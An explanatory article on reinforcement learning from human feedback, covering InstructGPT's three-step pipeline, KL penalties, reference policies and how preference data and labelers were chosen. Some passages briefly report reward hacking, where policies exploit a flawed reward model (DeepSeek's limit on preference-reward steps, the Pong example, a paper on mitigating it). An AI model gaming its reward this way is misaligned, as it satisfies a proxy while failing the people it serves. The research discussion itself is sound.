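# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the standard offline alignment pipeline for language models

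## Background: from pretrained language models to training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers is better. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. RLHF supplies the reward when nobody can write a formula for it. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its output serves as the reward.

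OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI announced that InstructGPT was now the default on its API. The models are no longer in use, but the method is. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats its three steps as the foundation of modern RLHF, although by 2026 the leading developers run many more rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

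### What a pretrained model predicts

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to real text, mostly from the internet. To generate text, the model samples the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a user, so GPT-3 treats an instruction as the opening of a document and outputs a likely continuation. In an example published by OpenAI, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since such a line could easily appear in a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head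 of alignment research at OpenAI, described the model in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." InstructGPT's response to the same request began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, argued that a bigger model is not inherently better at following a user's intent, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. GPT-3 did better when users put a few worked examples before their question, which suggests that it already had much of the ability. OpenAI took that view, saying that the later training "unlocks" what the model had learned in pretraining. It argued from the fact that this training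 used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which makes the view plausible but does not test it.

### Prompts, responses and policies

The prompt, written x, is the text given to the model, and the response, y, is the whole text it returns. A policy, written π(y|x), is a language model viewed as assigning a probability to each possible response to a prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens as it generates each token in turn, so a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1.

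The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that maps each situation to probabilities over actions. Lambert explains that the setting is much simpler for language models than is usual in reinforcement learning. The prompt is the situation, and the entire response counts as one action. The model normally receives one reward, for the complete response. The response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, whereas a robot's movements change the situation it faces next.

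Training changes the policy, and RLHF needs a measure of how much. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the frozen model from which training starts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all responses y.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, an explanation and a list of further requests. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the explanation 0.9 and the list 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them here gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. RLHF puts the trained policy first, so the average is over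 the responses that the trained policy produces.

If the reference policy instead gives the explanation a probability of only 0.01 and the trained policy stays the same, the divergence rises tenfold to about 3.8, because the trained policy gives a high probability to a response that the reference policy almost never produces. RLHF uses a KL penalty to discourage this kind of departure, and a weight β sets the penalty's strength.

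### From game clips to instructions

The method was first developed for tasks other than language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the system trained on the network's score. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a reward by hand, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Learning from comparisons was already an old idea, but the 2017 work reduced the human feedback needed to less than 1% of the system's interactions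 with its environment, which made the approach practical for deep neural networks.

When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, results were poor. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and rallies went on indefinitely. The reward network had learned only part of the goal from early play, and the system then maximized that part. They concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training. The standard pipeline for language models largely doesn't follow this advice.

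In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They treated the model as a policy and subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, partly to keep the text coherent and partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. The method needed very little data to change style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, with a labeler choosing the best of four continuations in each, people preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

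Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labelers liked that, possibly because copying is a quick sign of accuracy. On four-way choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with their labelers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% (chance is 25%). Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether it helps to collect comparisons during training rather than only beforehand, a question the Pong result had raised. It made no difference for style, but for the Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with continuing collection 71% of the time.

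Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, also trained models to write summaries, and tried to improve the quality of the human judgements. They trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement, which reached 77% between labelers and researchers on two-way choices. They also stopped collecting comparisons continuously, and instead sent them out in large batches and retrained on everything gathered so far. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The feedback models' longer summaries explain part of the effect, but after a correction for length, people still preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time. The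 result does not prove that batches are harmless, because model size, labeler training and the collection schedule all changed together, and some batches included summaries from newer policies.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summarization to the varied prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's interface, such as requests for stories, brainstorming, rewriting and factual answers. Labelers could no longer rely on one definition of a good summary, so they had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. The labelers preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

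### The three steps

With the moon-landing request as the prompt, the first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A labeler writes a good answer for a six-year-old, and GPT-3 trains to imitate it along with thousands of other written answers. The SFT model usually serves as the reference policy. In the second step, the SFT model generates several answers to the request and a labeler ranks them, perhaps putting a short, plain account above one that brings in orbital mechanics. A separate network, the reward model, trains on many such rankings to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. In the third step, the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes a new answer. The reward model scores it, the KL penalty lowers that score according to how far the policy has diverged from the reference policy, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring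 answers more probable. No person reads this answer during training. OpenAI kept a separate dataset for each step, so a real prompt may not have gone through all three.

The pipeline is offline when it uses only human comparisons collected before policy training begins, although researchers dispute this use of the term. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a developer can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs. Most of their comparisons used outputs from the supervised models, and some used outputs from policies already trained with PPO.

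### Why people compare responses

The simplest alternative would be to stop after the first step and collect more written answers. One objection is that people can often recognise good behaviour they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's, which nobody can control well enough to demonstrate the desired behaviour. Another objection, raised in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), is that a system trained by imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance.

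When a model learns to write by imitation, the training objective also fails to distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, as Stiennon and colleagues pointed out. It pushes the model to give probability to every human example, including the bad ones. The group's models trained on human feedback outperformed the human-written summaries, which is fairly direct evidence that imitation has a ceiling and that training on comparisons can lift a model above it.

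Direct comparisons can be more reliable than scores, even though anyone who has scored a set of items can sort them and read off every comparison. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon's crowdworking platform, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numbers and others chose between pairs. In all seven, comparisons derived from the numbers contained more errors or disagreement than direct comparisons. For distances between cities, the error rates were 46% and 17%, and the median participant took 305 seconds to give numbers and 84 to compare. The gap was small for rating advertising taglines, the task closest to judging prose, at 31% against 29%. People evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and checking which number is larger. Scores also reflect each rater's own leniency or severity, which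 can change over a session.

A single comparison still yields only one bit of information, and Shah and colleagues derived from this that comparing beats scoring only when the comparisons have low enough noise. Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. In early trials with text, Ziegler and colleagues saw that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

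Newer evidence also mostly favors comparing over rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight annotators worked faster and agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI judges. Two models' verdicts on pieces of advice correlated at 0.71 when the models compared the pieces directly and at 0.36 when they scored each one separately. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often, which matters because two models can agree and both be wrong.

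Comparisons are least reliable when the two responses are about equally good. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, argues that a forced choice then becomes arbitrary and adds noise to the data. This problem is common with language models because two responses sampled from the same policy tend to be similar. A comparison also doesn't record absolute quality, so the better of two bad responses still enters the dataset as the preferred one. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate responses on a seven-point scale when evaluating their models, but they trained the reward model only on rankings.

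## The supervised model that serves as reference policy

The model produced by supervised fine-tuning serves several purposes in the rest of the pipeline, but researchers sometimes use different models for different purposes.

### Learning from demonstrations

The responses that labelers write for this step are called demonstrations, and training makes them more probable by minimizing a loss. For a set of prompts x with demonstrations y, the loss is

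L(π) = −Σ ln π(y|x), summed over all pairs (x, y).

Since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. At each position the model receives the prompt and the labeler's text so far, and the loss grows by −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeler's next token. Pretraining uses the same objective on different text. A response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If an update raises those probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.43.

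Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model on about 13,000 prompts. Labelers wrote 11,295 and customers supplied 1,430. Early in the project, customers rarely typed instructions into GPT-3, so labelers made up tasks, some of them based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. Labelers also wrote instructions with several worked examples. From an instruction with K examples, the researchers built K training items, each using one example as the question and the other K − 1 as context, so the number of distinct tasks is smaller than 11,295.

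The demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for prompts written by labelers and 39 for those from customers. Based on average lengths, the whole set, including the validation data, contains about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels.

### Sixteen epochs

Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model they used as a baseline in their evaluations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Its loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first epoch, which is normally a sign to stop training. But further epochs kept raising both the reward model's score and people's ratings of the responses. The researchers therefore chose the final version by reward-model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than the held-out loss did.

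This is probably because the loss measures how well the model predicts a labeler's exact words. A model that has become very confident in one phrasing incurs a large loss when the labeler chose another, even if the model's own answer is better than before.

Choosing a version this way requires a trained reward model, so the baseline depended on the second step of the pipeline as well as the first. The method also made the baseline harder for the PPO models to beat, because the researchers chose the baseline using the same kind of score that PPO maximizes.

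### The supervised models in InstructGPT

The main text of the InstructGPT paper uses "SFT" for two different models, and only the appendix distinguishes them. The model that started reinforcement learning was trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and a frozen copy of it served as the reference policy for the KL penalty.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Use |
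|---|---|---|
| First supervised model | Demonstrations on labelers' prompts | Beta release in early 2021, which brought in customers' instructions |
| Baseline | 16 epochs of demonstrations | Comparison in the evaluations |
| Starting model for PPO | 2 epochs of demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data | Initial policy and anchor for the KL penalty |
| Pretrained GPT-3 | None | Anchor in one set of experiments |

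Ouyang and colleagues tried training the supervised model for one and two epochs, with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data. Only the 10% mixture stood out in human ratings of the resulting PPO models, but the researchers judged that the exact choice mattered little.

The PPO model and the baseline were trained separately from GPT-3, so comparing them does not show how PPO changed the model it started from. If longer supervised training helps as much as the researchers found, the two-epoch model was probably weaker than the baseline, and the comparison understates what PPO added.

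### One reference policy, three jobs

Later theory usually assumes a single π_ref. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use it both to generate the responses that people compare and to anchor the KL penalty. Training normally starts from π_ref too.

When one model does all three jobs, the penalty starts at zero because the policy and the reference are identical. A policy that stays near the reference also stays near the kind of responses people judged, where the reward model is most likely to be accurate. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses this arrangement, but with an AI judge. The SFT model makes several attempts at each task, and a language model scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, then trains the policy on about 21,000 pairs of attempts, with the frozen SFT model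 as the reference.

If the policy starts from a model other than the reference policy, it incurs a penalty before reinforcement learning has changed it. For example, if the policy starts from the supervised model but the reference is pretrained GPT-3, the penalty pulls the policy away from what it learned in supervised fine-tuning.

A mismatch between the anchor and the source of the compared responses is more serious, because the penalty then no longer measures distance from the data. Suppose another company's model wrote the compared explanations of the moon landing, in a style that the SFT model almost never produces. If the policy stays near the SFT model, it produces responses of a kind that nobody compared, and if it moves towards the compared ones, it incurs a large penalty. InstructGPT had a mild version of this problem, since its compared responses came from several supervised policies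 and some PPO policies.

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, separated the reference policy more sharply from the sources of the preference data when they trained a model to answer hotel reviews. Their SFT model was both the starting point for training and the reference policy, while hotel managers wrote the preferred responses and GPT-4 generated the rejected ones. The SFT model had learned from the managers' replies, so it resembled only the preferred half of the data. Wang and Ge argued that the KL penalty is too conservative because it ties the policy to the quality of the data, whatever that quality is. They replaced it with a looser constraint that keeps the policy within the range of the data without making it match the data's proportions.

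*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, argues that DPO cannot learn a preferred response that the reference policy would never generate, and that the training signal for such a response vanishes. "Cannot" is too strong, since a language model gives every response some probability. But DPO measures progress relative to the reference policy, so raising a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion counts as a large gain, even though the model will still almost never produce it.

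The same relative measure causes trouble when the reference policy ranks a pair wrongly. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response 100 times as probable as the preferred one, and training reduces that ratio to two. DPO counts this as a fiftyfold improvement, so the training signal weakens even though the trained policy still favors the worse response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this premature satisfaction and treats it as a tradeoff for the stability that the reference policy provides.

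*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately bad reference policies. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from part of a preference dataset, then ran DPO from that model on the remaining, correctly labeled pairs. The final model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, was about 17% when they used 20% of the data for the initial fine-tuning and about 15% when they used 30%. The fine-tuned model was both the starting point for DPO and the reference policy, and the second run had fewer good pairs to learn from, so the experiment does not show how much the bad reference itself lowered the win rate.

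### References in 2025 and 2026

The reference policy is still usually a frozen copy of the policy, taken after SFT and before any reinforcement learning, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). The copy needs no further training, but it has to process every response the policy generates, which takes a lot of compute at scale.

SFT data has changed more. Lambert contrasts InstructGPT's roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, with about a million in Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024. Other language models generated most of the Tülu 3 examples. SFT also no longer always comes first. For DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to generate much of a new SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples, then ran reinforcement learning again.

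Some developers now replace the reference policy during training. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes copying the latest policy into the reference every 400 steps. The related model R1-Zero had no SFT and trained for 10,400 steps, enough to replace the reference about 25 times. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a small supervised stage to R1's training.

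Other teams reset the reference when training goes wrong. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did so after a sudden drop in programming scores or a spike in KL divergence, and cleared the optimizer's stored state at the same time. *ARMOR* (2026) compares fixed schedules. Resetting every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to a higher peak than never resetting in each case. A run whose reference was a checkpoint from the model's best period also ended well above one whose reference was a checkpoint from after its decline.

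Resetting the reference policy to the trained policy lets further training move the model farther from the original. With a KL penalty, each response's probability under the ideal policy is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the moon explanation and the list of further requests each have a reference probability of 0.5, and the explanation's factor is three times the list's. Their probabilities under the ideal policy are then 0.75 and 0.25. If that policy becomes the new reference, the same factors produce 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of this second policy is about 0.07 nats from the new reference but 0.37 nats from the original. Halving β and keeping the original reference would lead to the same ideal policy.

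*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference policy with weakening the penalty on a schedule, chosen so that both methods have the same optimal policy at every stage. The schedule did better than a constant β, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region found to be good in the previous round, while a weaker penalty towards the original model does not.

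Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason why a fixed reference can stall training. In their example, the starting model produces the best response at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training increases the average reward but at first makes the best response exponentially rare. Each response's update is proportional to its current probability, so a common, fairly good response can crowd out a rarer and better one, whose training signal then almost disappears. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to protect the best response. Training needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the maximum reward, while a simplified PPO with resets and a strong penalty needs roughly 1/ε³.

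The proof for PPO covers only simplified policies with fixed features, and the theory assumes that the reward is correct. These conditions are reasonable for studying mathematics problems with checkable answers. In RLHF, however, the reward model is an estimate, and a method that maximizes it more efficiently may also exploit its errors more efficiently.

Some developers do not penalize the policy for moving away from the SFT model. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on reasoning with tools, starts reinforcement learning from an SFT model but sets the KL coefficient to zero, so that model serves only as the starting point. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

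Dropping the penalty is not always safe. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes small experiments with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The models were trained from scratch, so there was no SFT model to use as an anchor, and the penalty measured divergence from the policy that generated the current batch. Without the penalty, training collapsed when rewards were sparse.

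Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek was more cautious with rewards based on human preferences, even though it was resetting the reference. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used these rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against the preference reward model could lead the policy to exploit that model's flaws.

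## How the preference dataset is collected

The second step of the pipeline needs a preference dataset, which is a stored set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The reward model learns what people want only from these pairs, so what it learns depends on who wrote the prompts, which models answered them, and who compared the answers. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* in the RLHF textbook describes collecting this data well as one of the most opaque parts of the method. InstructGPT is an exception, because Ouyang and colleagues published most of the details.

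### Where the prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on responses to 33,207 prompts. Labelers wrote 6,623 of these and OpenAI's customers wrote 26,584, whereas labelers had written most of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. By this point customers were using the first supervised model in the Playground, OpenAI's interface for trying out its models, where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI could train on what they entered. The researchers left out requests from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get from the people using them.

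A few heavy users could easily have dominated this collection, for example by submitting one advertising template hundreds of times with different products. The researchers therefore removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 per user (per organization, according to the paper's appendix). The training set averages 5.35 prompts per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers. The researchers also split the data by user, so no customer's prompts appear in both the training and validation sets. With a random split, near-copies of one template could have ended up in both, making the reward model look more accurate on new prompts than it was.

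Labelers sorted the prompts by use. The requests below are based on examples that the researchers wrote to imitate real ones.

| Use | Share | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
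| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | State the moral of a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |
| Other | 3.5% | Finish an ambiguous fragment |

Few of these requests had answers that a program could check. The prompts also rarely involved contested questions, and only 1.1% of the training prompts asked for a moral judgement. About 96% of OpenAI's prompts were in English.

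### From a ranking to pairs

For each prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine responses, most of them from supervised models and some from policies already trained with PPO. The labeler first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then the labeler ranked all the responses from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

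A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because pairing each response with the K − 1 others counts every pair twice. Suppose a labeler ranks four explanations of the moon landing in the order A, B, C, D. Then A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, which makes 6 pairs. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. If the labeler ties B with C, that pair drops out of the training data.

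Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank responses to collect comparisons faster. A labeler who ranks nine responses reads nine texts and produces 36 pairs, but would have to read 72 texts to compare those pairs one at a time. Ranking the responses to 33,207 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped ties.

These pairs contain less information than their number suggests. Four responses can be put in only 24 orders, so a ranking of four carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, although it produces six pairs. A ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits and produces 36 pairs. A labeler who misreads the best of nine responses and puts it last reverses eight of those pairs. Because pairs from the same ranking overlap in this way, the researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt together when they fitted the reward model. A ranking also can't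 record inconsistency. Someone who compares pairs separately may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but must choose a single order when ranking all three.

### The labelers and how often they agreed

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, the researchers also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise.

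The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that produced no training data and took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently wasn't needed for this level of agreement, although the two groups may have judged different material.

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. If every pair had a correct answer and each labeler independently found it with probability p, two labelers would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under this model, 72.6% agreement implies that p is about 84%, or roughly one wrong label in six. Real disagreement varies more between pairs, because some are easy, some leave labelers choosing almost at random, and on others people want different things.

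In the InstructGPT data, a careless choice cannot be distinguished from a considered minority view, because most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor to limit costs. Most RLHF projects report even less than InstructGPT did. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methodology sections of most major RLHF papers.

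Even good agreement doesn't show that people hold their preferences firmly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested RLHF for choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. Annotators did not detect the swaps. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no change on standard metrics, so a developer relying on those metrics would not notice the problem.

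### Instructions that changed

While labeling the training data, contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues reversed this order for most tasks. An evaluator could still rate a much more helpful response higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task did not involve a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice.

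The researchers said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But training for them would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, and the researchers worried that it would start refusing innocent ones, so they left that problem for later. As a result, if a customer asked for something harmful, the training instructions favored the response that complied, while the evaluation instructions usually favored one that did not. The evaluations therefore tested the models partly on a standard that the reward model had not learned.

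The researchers also told labelers to reward humility about what is known, and they suspected that, as a side effect, the reward model learned to favor hedged answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately.

### Whose preferences the data record

Ouyang and colleagues listed several groups whose preferences shaped the data, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. The labelers made the choices, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers determined the topics, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company may want its chatbot to keep people talking for longer than is good for them. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers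 from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks.

Nineteen labelers answered a demographic survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%.

Whether it matters that this group was small and unusual depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgements: extension, evidence and authority. If labelers extend the developer's judgement to more examples than its staff can read, it makes sense to hire a small team that agrees with the researchers. InstructGPT's screening fits this role best. If labelers' judgements are evidence about which answers are accurate or useful, expertise matters more. If labelers are meant to have the authority to decide how a model should behave towards everyone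 it affects, 40 contractors chosen by the developer have a weak claim to that authority.

Critics have mostly focused on who has the authority to decide how models behave. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that most relied on fewer than 100 people to train or evaluate a model. In Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. Only nine of the 50 papers on large language models documented their workforce well, including InstructGPT's. Kirk and colleagues described the typical annotator as an American aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree. Most of InstructGPT's respondents don't fit that description, but the broader complaint that a few people have a great deal of influence over models used by many does apply to InstructGPT.

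In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers. The pretrained model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative respondents and 0.774 with liberal ones. The scores for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, were 0.661 and 0.721.

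The tuned model resembled both groups less, and the drop was larger for conservatives. One reason is that it tended to give a single answer, approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while real groups are divided. The comparison doesn't show that the labelers' own politics caused the shift, because the models differ in other ways and the labelers followed OpenAI's instructions.

One reply to these criticisms is to recruit more widely and record who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people, including samples that match the British and American censuses, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also argues for keeping individual labels. Once a developer merges the labels, training rewards a decisive answer equally whether annotators were nearly unanimous or almost evenly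 split.

Another approach, suggested by Ouyang and colleagues, is to train separate models for different groups. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, objected that more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States and Britain. They instead started with answers to an international values survey from 100 people in each of 20 countries. They used language models to turn these answers into about 500,000 synthetic items, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries. This reduced the gap between the model's responses and a country's measured cultural profile by up to 27.7% relative to strong baselines. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' responses more typical of their countries' values.

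The conversion lost some information. A simple classifier could identify a respondent's country 89.4% of the time from the survey answers but 78.0% of the time from the synthetic data (chance is 20%). The survey respondents also never compared any responses, which is a more basic limitation. A language model predicted their preferences from their opinions on matters such as family, work and leisure.

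Personalization fits a separate reward to each user. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) notes that the evidence for it is mixed, since ordinary methods often do as well or better. Kang offers a possible explanation by modeling each user's reward as a weighted sum of features that all users share, such as brevity or warmth. Efficient learning then requires that the users' weights, taken together, cover every feature that can change which response is best. If the users in the data are too similar, some of those features remain poorly determined, even with many users.

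### Preferences that the responses hide

A broader group of labelers doesn't help if the responses are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the dataset cannot record this difference.

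Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and tested 21 models on the same everyday prompts. People varied widely in the values they preferred in a response. The models' English responses nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Four responses sampled independently from a model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not reliably help.

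The researchers raised the figure to 60% with a simple change, asking one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. They also trained models to favor particular values. With independently sampled responses, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict. With the diverse sets, they won about 70–90% of the time. An AI judge supplied the preferences, which is reasonable for testing whether the responses contain the necessary contrast but doesn't show how well the method works with people, whose choices are less consistent.

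### Public human data

Several public datasets are larger or better documented than the early ones, including Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built using diverse sampling. HH-RLHF, in the table below, comes from Anthropic's early work.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
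| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | Over 6,400 | 3 to 5 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the dataset of the same name, which NVIDIA released. Its annotators came from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models. Each used a three-step scale to record how much better the preferred response was and justified the choice in a sentence or two.

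For each item, the researchers then kept the three judgements that agreed most, and discarded the item if those three differed by more than two points. The remaining labels had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the researchers had already removed the strongest disagreements, this figure is a poor measure of how often the annotators originally agreed. Such filtering suits code, where a dissenting annotator may have missed a bug, but it is harder to defend for matters of taste, where it removes the disagreement that *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues for preserving.

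Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. One reason is cost. A small contract with a data company costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with new data arriving weekly and much of the early data unusable. Contracts also often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Many new teams therefore use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model instead of human data.

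### Labels from AI models

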